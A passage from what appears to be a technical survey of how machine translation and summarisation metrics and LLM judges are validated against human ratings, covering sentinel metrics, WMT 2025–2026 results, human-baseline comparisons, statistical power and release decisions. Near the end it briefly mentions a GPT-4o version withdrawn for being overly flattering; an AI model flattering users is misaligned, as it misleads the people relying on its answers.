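Within each text, the metric ranks the translations in the opposite order from the raters, and the correlation is −1. But pooling the six translations gives +0.98, because both sets of scores are about 30 points higher for the easy text. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) prove in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that the Pearson correlation between two lists of scores equals the correlation between all their pairwise differences. Here, nine of the 15 pairs match an easy-text translation with a hard-text one, and the large score differences in those nine outweigh the smaller ones in the other six.

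Whether this is a fault depends on how the metric is used. A metric that recognises hard texts would help a publisher decide which of 500 translated pages need a human check, because the publisher is comparing different texts. It would be useless for choosing between two translations of the same page.

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues proposed a way to detect the problem. They trained "sentinel" metrics on past human ratings but withheld information that any real metric would need. The source-only sentinel predicts a translation's quality from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. The translation-only sentinel is given neither the source nor a reference, so it can detect clumsy wording but cannot check the meaning. If a sentinel ranks well, the statistic or the data is flawed.

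Dilanni and Deutsch compared four statistics on the English-to-German data from 2024. Ranks among the 26 metrics are in brackets.

| | Pearson, all texts pooled | Pearson, averaged over texts | Tie-calibrated accuracy | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET (trained metric) | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| GEMBA-ESA (LLM judge) | 0.282 (12) | 0.361 (7) | 0.507 (7) | 0.319 (9) |
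| BERTScore | 0.201 (18) | 0.229 (18) | 0.435 (18) | 0.241 (15) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0 (25) |

When scores were pooled across source texts, the source-only sentinel, which receives no translations, ranked above both BLEU and BERTScore. It ranked last when only translations of the same text were compared. Even with this restriction, the translation-only sentinel ranked sixth by tie-calibrated accuracy, ahead of an LLM judge that had access to the source.

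### Large errors and small ones

The fourth column of the table is Dilanni and Deutsch's own statistic, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For every pair of translations of the same text, it takes the difference between the human scores, d_H, and the difference between the metric's scores, d_M. It then calculates one correlation over the differences from all texts. Because each pair counts in both directions, the differences average zero and the formula simplifies to

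PDP = Σ d_H d_M / √(Σ d_H² × Σ d_M²)

If every text has the same number of translations, this is equivalent to subtracting each text's average from its scores and then pooling the results. In the example with the easy and hard texts, PDP is −1.

Tie-calibrated accuracy gives a metric as much credit for detecting a misplaced comma as for detecting a reversed meaning, if each decides the order of a pair. PDP gives more credit for the larger difference. To measure how much this matters, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each category of error in professional translators' annotations. Each metric counted the errors in its own category perfectly and ignored all others. The metrics' PDP scores correlated more strongly with the average severity of the errors in their category (a rank correlation of 0.74) than with the number of errors (0.40). Their tie-calibrated accuracy correlated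 more strongly with the number of errors (0.66) than with severity (0.30). This may explain the translation-only sentinel's sixth place, since fluency errors are often numerous but minor.

Like any Pearson correlation, PDP is sensitive to extreme scores. When Dilanni and Deutsch added random noise to a set of scores, PDP changed less than tie-calibrated accuracy did, but one extreme score affected it more. They consider sensitivity to extreme scores the lesser problem because evaluators can find and cap them.

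Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so there is no independent standard for choosing between such statistics. Dilanni and Deutsch rely on two expectations: sentinels should rank low, and a second set of human ratings should rank high. On the 2023 English-to-German data, two further rounds of human ratings ranked first and second under PDP, but fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy. The first expectation is hard to dispute, but the second assumes that people are better raters than any metric. It would be circular to choose a statistic for that reason and then use it to show that people outperform LLM judges.

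### Which systems take part

The set of systems can favour one type of metric over another even without an outlier. Shayegh and Kazemi divide the penalties that human annotators give a system into an adequacy part a, for errors of meaning, and a fluency part f, for unnatural or ungrammatical wording. The part that varies more from system to system has more influence on the human ranking. They express the balance as

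β = var(a) / (var(a) + var(f))

Suppose a and f are unrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1, so β is 0.9. A metric that detects only errors of meaning then has a correlation of 3/√10, or 0.95, with the total human score, while a metric that detects only errors of fluency has a correlation of 0.32. If the standard deviations were 1 and 3, the correlations would swap, and the fluency metric would rank higher even though neither metric had changed.

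Shayegh and Kazemi found that this balance differs substantially between WMT datasets. They report that *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) had shown that the systems in recent WMT data favour metrics that are sensitive to meaning. It tried to correct this by adding artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi object that such systems are unrepresentative and that nobody knows the correct balance. They instead weight the real systems unequally so that β reaches a value the evaluator has chosen. For example, a hospital that translates discharge instructions could choose a high value because a dosing error matters far more than an awkward sentence.

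### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, WMT used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for single segments. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

| | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
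| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest score for ranking systems. At the segment level, however, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore led, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a sentinel metric that had no access to the source text.

The source-only sentinel always predicts a tie, so its score implies that people tied about 19% of the pairs. A metric that never predicted a tie and guessed the order at random would get half of the remaining 81% right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. YiSi-1's segment-level accuracy of 0.558 is only a little better than guessing. Claude 4's 0.352 is worse, even though Claude 4 was among the best at ranking systems.

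Coarse scores could produce this combination. If a judge gives 85 to two translations that people scored 88 and 74, it predicts a tie and gets the pair wrong. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties, which helps metrics with continuous scores, but it cannot break a tie that a judge has already made. Averaging over a whole test set would still reveal the difference between two systems. The averages in the table cannot confirm this explanation, but GEMBA-v2, a purpose-built metric that uses a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, scored 0.533, which is a reason to doubt that the language models themselves are the cause.

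Lavie and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the unusual results. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts, the segments were whole paragraphs, each language pair had fewer segments than in earlier years, and the languages and translation quality varied more. Some translation systems had also been tuned to the trained metrics, which lowered those metrics' agreement with human raters at the system level.

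In 2026, LLM judges led at both the system and segment levels. *Hy-MT3* reproduces part of the WMT26 results, averaged over eight language pairs. The system-level scores are again soft pairwise accuracy, but the segment-level scores are PDP.

| | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
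| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

Tencent's team concludes that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed conventional metrics such as chrF, but gemba-poly, which uses an older open model, scored below chrF at both the system and segment levels, so the advantage is limited to the strongest judges. The team's own judge, TransRubric, which runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.920 for systems and 0.744 for segments, close to the scores of the same model's official entry. The team's list of ten WMT entries does not include YiSi-1, the segment-level leader of 2025.

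It is tempting to conclude that language models overtook the older metrics at the segment level within a year. But WMT (2026) changed almost everything else as well:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Segment-level statistic | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
| Human ratings | Mostly ESA, one translation at a time | Contrastive ESA, three translations at a time |
| References | Professional translations made from scratch | Post-edited or automatically selected machine translations |
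| Language pairs in the average | 14 | 8 |

The new statistic, PDP, does not favour LLM judges in every dataset. In the 2024 data, switching from tie-calibrated accuracy to PDP moved GEMBA-ESA down from seventh to ninth place and BERTScore up from 18th to 15th. But human raters had tied 43% of the pairs in those data, compared with about 19% in 2025, so tie-calibrated accuracy penalised judges with coarse scores less in 2024. PDP might have improved the judges' position much more in 2025.

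The new references may have put reference-based metrics at a disadvantage. A post-edited machine translation probably shares wording with the output of the system that produced the draft, so chrF and BERTScore could favour that system and others like it. The Gemini and GPT-5.6 judges in the table did not use references.

The new human ratings are harder to assess. Showing three translations together made raters more consistent in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, which would raise the maximum agreement any metric could reach. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe how uncertainty about the new ratings affected their entry, a low-cost LLM judge. Part of the task was to separate error-free translations from the rest, which requires a cut-off score. They could not know whether the best cut-off for the 2025 ratings would suit the new ones, so they preferred prompts whose performance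 changed little when the cut-off moved.

The 2026 results therefore support only the claim that, with that year's texts, ratings and statistic, the best judges matched people's preferences better than chrF or BERTScore did, for both segments and systems. They do not show how much of the change since 2025 came from better models. Scoring the 2025 judges with PDP on the 2025 data would separate the effect of changing the statistic from the effects of the other changes.

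### Comparing a judge with a person

A segment-level score of 0.736 is also hard to interpret without knowing what a person would have scored. In 2025, WMT collected a second human rating for most language pairs, partly to allow this comparison, but the ratings arrived too late for a complete analysis.

Tencent's team compared TransRubric with the ten annotators described earlier. TransRubric agreed with the gold scores on 59.9% of pairs, which put it fourth among the 11 raters. The design favours the annotators because the gold scores were based on their own, but it also favours TransRubric because each of its scores was the average of two language models' scores, while each annotator worked alone. A fairer test would also have averaged the scores of pairs of annotators.

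A more common mistake is to compare the judge with the panel's average rating but compare people only with each other. An average is easier to agree with than a single rating. Suppose any two raters correlate at 0.37, so the average of six has a reliability of 0.78 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A seventh person, no better than the others, would correlate with that average at √(0.37 × 0.78), or about 0.54. A language model that rated exactly like this person would therefore appear to agree with people much better than people agree with each other.

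The solution is to hold out one rater at a time and compare both the judge and that rater with the rest of the panel. In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror turned this idea into a formal procedure, the alternative annotator test, which requires at least three annotators. For each item, the program checks whether the judge is at least as close to the remaining annotators as the held-out annotator is, and whether the held-out annotator is at least as close as the judge. Both are true if they are equally close. Let ρ_judge and ρ_person be the shares of items on which each condition holds. A statistical test then asks whether

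ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε

The margin ε accounts for the judge being cheaper and faster than a person. The program repeats the test, holding out each annotator in turn, and the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

For example, suppose the judge is at least as close on 75 of 100 items and the held-out annotator on 80. With ε = 0.15, the judge needs more than 65%, and the statistical test determines whether 100 items are enough to be confident that it exceeds that threshold. With ε = 0, it would need more than 80% and would fail. Choosing ε therefore means deciding how much quality to give up for lower costs. A pass means that the judge could reasonably replace one member of this panel on this kind of item. That is a low standard if the members barely agree, because a judge that scored at random could then come about as close to the others as a real member does.

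He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied a similar correction to three published tests of LLM judges in software engineering. The judges rated code summaries, messages describing code changes, and the readability of code. The panels had three, six and nine raters. For each test, the researchers used the judge that had done best in the original study. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the nine comparisons.

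| | Judge and panel's median | Raters with each other | Held-out rater and median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code readability (Mistral Large) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Change messages: why the code changed (GPT-4) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Change messages: what changed (GPT-4) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Summaries of Java code: adequate content (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The judges scored below the held-out rater, the matched human baseline, in all nine comparisons, although the difference for readability was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first two columns suggests instead that the judges beat people at assessing readability and how well a message explains the reason for a change.

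He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine ratings from several agents. None consistently improved on the original judges. The three newer models ran with prompts that the original studies had selected for older ones, so better prompts might have raised their scores. In one exception, the multi-agent method CodeVisionary reached an alpha of 0.52 on readability, against 0.40 for the held-out rater. This lead was not significant in the main analysis, but it became significant when the researchers compared the judge and the held-out rater with the same eight people.

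### Disputed items

LLM judges often appear strongest on items that divide human raters. On code summaries to which three raters gave three different marks, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median mark was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. This lead remained when a rater was held out. Taken at face value, this means the model's scores reflected a consensus that the raters had missed.

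He and colleagues show that the method of selecting these summaries can produce such a lead by itself. Suppose two raters give a summary 2 and 5 out of 5. The summary counts as disputed because their marks are far apart, so the selection guarantees low agreement between them. A third person's mark played no part in the selection and will often fall between theirs, closer to each of the two than they are to each other.

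To test this, the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters. By this measure, an ordinary member of the panel would have appeared to outperform human raters by more than the model did.

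Panels of six raters allow a cleaner check, because three can select the disputed items and the other three can serve as the standard. He and colleagues did this for messages explaining why code had changed, averaging over all 20 ways of choosing the first three raters. GPT-4's apparent lead on disputed messages was 0.24 when they compared it with agreement among raters, but only 0.06 against a held-out rater and 0.03 with the divided panel. When they compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of a median, a statistically significant lead of 0.07 remained, so it may have a slight advantage on these messages.

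Selecting only undisputed items biases the results in the opposite direction. If an evaluator keeps only messages that all six raters marked the same way, human agreement is perfect by definition and any judge will look worse. When He and colleagues used five raters to select the messages and tested the sixth, human alpha fell from 1 to 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures, so selection alone does not explain its weakness on clear cases.

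For studies that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item i, let J_i be the judge's average distance from the human ratings, H_i the average distance between the human raters, and R_i the expected distance of a scorer that draws marks at random, in proportion to how often people used them. Then

HCA = Σ w_i (R_i − J_i) / Σ w_i (R_i − H_i)

where the weight w_i is R_i − H_i, or zero if that is negative. A judge that does no better than random marks scores 0, and one that comes as close to the raters as they come to each other scores 1.

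The weights make items count more when people agree on them. If all five marks on a scale are equally common, an item with ratings of 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, while one with ratings of 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero. GPT-4 scored 0.87 for judging why code had changed and 0.75 for judging what had changed. On readability, CodeVisionary scored 1.13, but that test separates judges poorly because the human raters' marks were not much closer to each other than random marks would be. Even Gemma 7B, a small open model, scored 0.79.

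Between 4% and 34% of the items have a weight of zero, depending on the criterion. HCA therefore does not measure how a judge handles the items people dispute most, and He and colleagues recommend keeping human reviewers for contested items.

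## Sample size, score differences and release decisions

A metric's measured agreement with people is an estimate from one set of texts and systems, and another set would have given a different figure. Classification accuracy is uncertain in the same way, but usually much less so. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen messages correctly, its 95% confidence interval is

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.9 ± 0.019

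or 88.1% to 91.9%. The method behind such an interval captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

Now suppose a metric's scores for 16 systems have a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with human scores. The observations are the systems, so n is 16 even if each system translated 1,000 texts. The usual interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, uses a transformed scale on which the errors roughly follow a bell curve:

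arctanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.8 and n = 16, this gives 0.555 to 1.642, which converts back to correlations of 0.50 and 0.93. The metric accounts for 25% of the variation in the human scores at the bottom of that range and 86% at the top. Getting an interval as narrow as the classifier's would require about 1,400 systems. WMT had around 20 per language pair in 2025, and rating more texts would not increase that number.

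### Wide intervals for summarisation metrics

Fisher's formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) found that scores for summaries generally do not, so they used bootstrapping instead. They drew systems and articles at random from the real dataset, allowing repeats, to build a new dataset of the same size. They then recalculated the correlation, repeated the process many times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

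For ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word sequences, the interval for Kendall's tau on SummEval's 16 systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 might therefore order from 9% to 54% of system pairs differently from human raters. On an older dataset with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true value lies near either extreme. They still conclude that a better ROUGE score does not necessarily mean better summaries, and that a team should not abandon a model just because its ROUGE score did not rise.

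The researchers also tested the intervals by splitting each dataset in half. The interval from one half contained the correlation in the other in 82–98% of trials, depending on the dataset. When they redrew only the articles and kept the systems fixed, the figure fell to 58–70%, so the choice of systems contributes more uncertainty than the choice of articles. Their target was 95%, which seems too strict because the correlation in the other half is also an estimate. If both estimates are equally noisy, an accurate 95% interval from one half would contain the other half's estimate only about 83% of the time. By this standard the intervals were too wide on two of the three datasets, including SummEval, so −0.09 to 0.84 probably overstates the uncertainty somewhat.

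Some of the uncertainty can easily be reduced by running the metric on more articles. SummEval's raters judged summaries of 100 articles, but a metric can score summaries of all 11,490 in the full test set. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that using the full test set narrowed the confidence intervals for these correlations by an average of 51% for SummEval and 16% for REALSumm, a dataset with 25 systems. The extra metric scores do not reduce the uncertainty in the human scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth estimate that two human rankings based on different samples of 100 articles would have a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85 with each other.

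### Detecting small differences

Researchers mostly use metrics to compare systems of similar quality. Deutsch and colleagues found that the average improvement reported in the summarisation papers they surveyed was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. They therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores.

| | All pairs | Pairs with similar scores |
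|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 (gap under 0.5) |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 (gap under 0.5) |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 (closest 20%) |

SummEval has 120 pairs of systems, and about 24 of them have ROUGE-1 scores within half a point of each other. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 orders about 13 of those pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly. With so few pairs, the true tau could be considerably higher. The human scores may also be too noisy to show which of two similar systems is better, in which case even a perfect metric would have a tau near zero. The results give little evidence that half-point gains mean anything, though they do not prove that such gains are meaningless. Deutsch and colleagues still expect a long run of reported gains to add up to better systems, because tau over all pairs is moderately high.

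A team could ask people to compare the systems instead, but many human studies are too small to detect a modest improvement. A study's power is the probability that it finds a statistically significant difference when a real one exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of all users would prefer. A study of 100 people would have a power of just over 80%, and a study of 25 people would have a power of about 30%.

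Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. With 25 people, a preference is significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 18 (72%) choose the same system. Any study of this size that finds a significant preference for the better system will therefore overstate its true share of 65%. With 100 people, 61 are enough, so a significant result can be close to the true share.

Card and colleagues examined 117 human comparisons from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 or fewer items, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. They then simulated studies using the variation among raters and texts in several large datasets. With variation typical of most of these datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a five-point scale). Even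 with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items.

Comparisons of accuracy can be underpowered too. MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, has 1,725 items. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would need to beat the best one of May 2020 by 1.62 percentage points for a study to have 80% power. Papers that claimed improvements on MRPC reported an average gain of only 0.63 points. For QQP, a similar test with 390,965 items, a gain of 0.11 points would be enough. But extra labels can be reused to test every later classifier, whereas each new summarisation system needs new human ratings.

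### When a biased metric beats a small human study

An automatic metric can score thousands of outputs, so its averages are very stable. But suppose people rate only 100 outputs from each of two systems, and system A is truly 1 point better than system B on a scale from 0 to 100. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured difference has a standard error of 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points, and A would score higher in only 61% of such studies.

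Now suppose a metric, converted to the same scale, understates A's 1-point lead by 0.5 points, and its measured difference has a standard error of only 0.3. It would still put A ahead about 95% of the time. If it understated the lead by 1.5 points, it would put A ahead only about 5% of the time, and a larger test set would lower that percentage further.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured this trade-off on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT 2016–2019. They resampled the ratings and texts to separate a metric's bias from random variation in the metric and human scores. Even with unlimited test data, BERTScore would put an estimated 8.6% of the pairs in the wrong order and BLEU 12.7%. Human evaluation with 600 ratings per system would have about the same error rate as BERTScore. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*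 cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation, so for translation a good metric could well be more reliable than a typical human study.

The metrics were much more biased for summaries. Even with unlimited data, five metrics would order 29–38% of the system pairs on SummEval incorrectly, and a much smaller human study could do better. The figure of 600 also depends on whose ratings are treated as correct. Wei and Jia assumed that WMT's raters, a mix of crowdworkers and researchers, would be right on average if there were enough of them. But professional translators ranked the 2020 systems quite differently from the crowd, so 600 such ratings may be less useful than they appear.

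Better raters would reduce the number of ratings a human study needs, but only up to a point. Wei and Jia, following earlier work by Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, separated rater noise from differences in true quality between outputs. A perfect annotator, who gave every translation the average score of unlimited raters, would remove only the noise. BERTScore was equivalent to about 300 ratings from such an annotator, half the number for ordinary raters, which implies that noise made up roughly half of the variance in ratings. The rest arises because any system translates some sentences better than others. Detecting a 1-point difference reliably would therefore take at least 10,000 ratings even from a perfect annotator. A 3-point difference would take about a ninth as many, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The top five Chinese-to-English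 systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

### Combining a metric with human ratings

Evaluators can combine a small human study with a biased metric. In *The Price of Debiasing Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang did this to estimate the quality of a single system. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use prediction-powered inference to do the same for the difference between two systems. The estimate comes from human ratings, and the metric corrects it when the texts chosen for rating happen to be unrepresentative.

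Suppose 2,100 texts are available and people can rate the two systems' outputs for 100 of them:

1. The team picks the 100 texts at random. People score system A 2.0 points higher than system B on average.
2. The metric scores the same outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and A leads by 0.05.
3. The metric scores both systems on the other 2,000 texts, where A leads by only 0.03. The 100 rated texts therefore seem to have favoured A.
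4. The team multiplies the discrepancy of 0.02 by a factor λ that converts it to the human scale. If λ is 40, the correction is 0.8 points, and the estimate of A's lead falls from 2.0 to 1.2.

In general, let h be the difference between the two systems' human scores on a text and m the difference between their metric scores. With L rated texts and U unrated ones,

estimate = average h (rated) + λ × (average m (unrated) − average m (rated))

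If the metric favours system A, it does so on the rated and unrated texts alike, so its bias cancels out in the brackets. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average however poor the metric is. The best λ is

λ = cov(h, m) / ((1 + L/U) × var(m))

If the metric's score differences are unrelated to people's, the covariance is zero and so is λ, which leaves the ordinary human average. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

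var(h)/L × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U))

where ρ is the correlation between h and m across texts. When there are many more unrated texts than rated ones, U/(L + U) is close to 1, and the share of human ratings saved is about ρ². A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%, so 75 rated texts do the work of 100. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, and one of 0.7 saves 49%. In the example with 100 rated and 2,000 unrated texts, a correlation of 0.5 would save 24%.

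Inconsistent raters limit how many ratings a metric can save. The metric's correlation with h cannot exceed the square root of the reliability of h, so the share of ratings saved cannot exceed the reliability. If h has a reliability of 0.37, even a perfect metric saves only 37% of the ratings.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets by hiding most of the human scores. They combined human scores for 20 to 200 texts with metric scores for 800 more, then compared the estimated difference with the difference across the whole dataset. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, were narrow but contained the true difference only 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with the human scores contained it close to the intended 95% of the time, and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals a little, though the trained metric MetricX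 narrowed them much more.

With few rated texts, the usual significance test can produce too many false positives, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. Their own intervals may be slightly too narrow because they used the same ratings to choose λ and to estimate the remaining error. They tested the method only on translation.

The rated texts must also be a random sample. Evaluators often prefer to rate texts that reveal differences between systems. In 2025, for example, WMT's annotators rated only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently. If a team applied the simple formula to such ratings, the metric's average might differ between rated and unrated texts because of how the team chose them, and the correction could introduce a new bias.

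Developers can also compare metrics by these savings. Gao and colleagues average ρ² over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. It ranks metrics quite differently from the usual system-level statistics and more like PDP, which also compares score differences on the same text. Because the ratio squares the correlation, it can be high even for a metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher. In that case λ is negative, which reverses the sign of the metric's score differences. A team that intends to use a metric without human ratings should therefore not choose it by this ratio.

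Another way to reduce the number of ratings needed is to collect fewer for systems that are unlikely to win. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) first have people rate every system on a few texts. Each system's chance of receiving the next rating is then inversely proportional to its current rank. With five systems, the leader gets about 44% of the new ratings and the last-placed system 9%. In simulations with WMT data, this ranked the top systems more accurately than spreading the ratings evenly. Because the rule depends only on rank, a leader that is already far ahead still gets the most new ratings. The researchers therefore also propose choosing the system whose next rating would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking.

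### How large a score gain should be

Development teams often have to decide from metric scores alone whether a new version is better than the current one. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) evaluated translation metrics for this use by pairwise accuracy, which WMT also used from 2021 to 2023. But a team can't infer from an accuracy of 80% over all pairs how far to trust a gain of 1 BLEU point.

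Lavie and colleagues used the 2025 WMT systems to estimate what such gains mean. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the difference in human scores was statistically significant. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human scores for each size of metric difference, and found the metric difference at which this probability reaches 80%. They did the same for the statistical significance of the metric difference. The table gives both thresholds for six metrics, pooled over 14 language pairs. The metrics use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

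| | 80% chance that the metric difference is significant | 80% chance that the human difference is significant |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A system that leads by 0.87 BLEU would probably also lead on another sample of similar texts, but that shows only that its wording reliably overlaps more with the references. People are likely to find a significant difference in quality only once the lead reaches 3.0. Across the six metrics, the threshold for a difference people would notice is 3 to 4.5 times the threshold for a reliable difference in score. Lavie and colleagues note that researchers often treat a gain of 0.5 BLEU as meaningful, but 0.5 is below both thresholds.

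A gain of 2 BLEU may still be a real improvement. The human threshold depends on how many translations people rated, so a larger study would have found smaller differences significant. The thresholds also come from systems by many different developers. Two versions of one system may make similar mistakes and use similar wording, so the same BLEU gain could mean something different for them. Lavie and colleagues offer the figures as a guide to what metric scores mean and warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

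### What passes the test

A team that relies on a fairly accurate metric can still accept many changes that are not improvements, because most of the changes it tries may not work. Suppose the team tests 100 candidate versions, of which 30 are real improvements, and the metric correctly classifies 80% of the improvements and 80% of the rest. The team would then accept 24 real improvements and 14 versions that are not improvements.

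| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 real improvements | 24 | 6 |
| 70 others | 14 | 56 |

Of the 38 candidates that pass, 24 are real improvements, or 63%. In general, if a fraction b of candidates are real improvements and the metric is right with probability a, the share of real improvements among those that pass is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With the same metric, the share falls to 31% if only 10 of the 100 candidates are real improvements, and rises to 80% if 50 are. Improvements tend to become rarer as a system matures, so the same score becomes weaker evidence.

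The metric's accuracy may also fall, because later versions tend to be closer in quality. The tau of 0.08 for ROUGE-1 on similar systems corresponds to an accuracy of 54%. At that accuracy, 33% of the candidates that pass would be real improvements, hardly more than the 30% expected from choosing at random. The team therefore needs to know the metric's accuracy on pairs as similar as its own versions. It can estimate this from past candidates that people have also compared, including some that failed on the metric.

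A stricter threshold makes a passing candidate more likely to be a real improvement, but it also rejects more real improvements. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are real improvements, and the threshold passes half of those and only 5% of the other 70. Then 15 real improvements and on average 3.5 others pass, so about 81% of the passing candidates are real improvements, but the team has rejected the other 15.

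A human study of the 38 candidates that passed the original test would lose fewer real improvements. If the study is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the metric's, about 19 real improvements and 3 other candidates remain, so about 87% of the remaining candidates are real improvements. The gain is smaller if the raters and the metric share a weakness, such as a preference for fluent but inaccurate text. The human study also can't recover the six real improvements that the metric rejected.

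Release decisions may need to give some mistakes more weight than others. A team can try a missed improvement again later, but a harmful release affects users immediately, and an average score may not reveal the harm. Suppose a new version leaves out a safety warning in 1 of every 500 translations, and each omission lowers that translation's score by 80 points out of 100. The average falls by only 0.16 points, which a small improvement elsewhere could offset. A random test set of 500 texts has a 37% chance of containing no such omission. A release can also go wrong in a way the team's tests do not measure, as happened in April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

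## Why a metric validated on one task or system can fail on another

A spam filter that is 94% accurate on office email may be only 80% accurate on text messages. The drop reflects the filter's performance, because both scores come from the same check of whether the filter's label matches the correct one. Someone has to label the text messages properly, but nobody has to validate the check again.

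Suppose a translation system's average score on a trained metric falls from 0.84 on news to 0.78 on medical abstracts. The translations may be worse, or the metric may be less accurate on medical text. The metric's error depends on the input, the output and the reference, so it can change when any of them changes. A published correlation with human ratings is measured on particular texts, systems and raters, so a team that changes any of these needs new evidence that the metric is accurate.

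Changing the data can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a metric wrongly takes 5 points off any sentence with a rare technical term. This hardly matters on news. On medical text, system A uses such terms correctly in 60% of its sentences, while system B replaces most of them with vague everyday words and uses them in 20%. A loses 3 points on average and B loses 1, so the metric ranks B higher unless A leads by more than 2 points before the penalty.

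### Word overlap outside translation

BLEU and similar metrics spread from translation to other tasks long before there was much evidence that they worked there. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 metrics on data-to-text generation, in which a system turns a structured record into a sentence. For example, it might turn a restaurant's name, area and price range into "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X". Crowdworkers rated 2,460 outputs from three systems on three datasets about restaurants and hotels.

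The highest positive correlation with human ratings of single outputs was 0.33, between the number of words per sentence and how informative people found one system's outputs on one dataset. On the other datasets, the same count reached at most 0.18. Across six combinations of system and dataset, four different word-based metrics came first for informativeness. Their correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while a random number reached 0.09.

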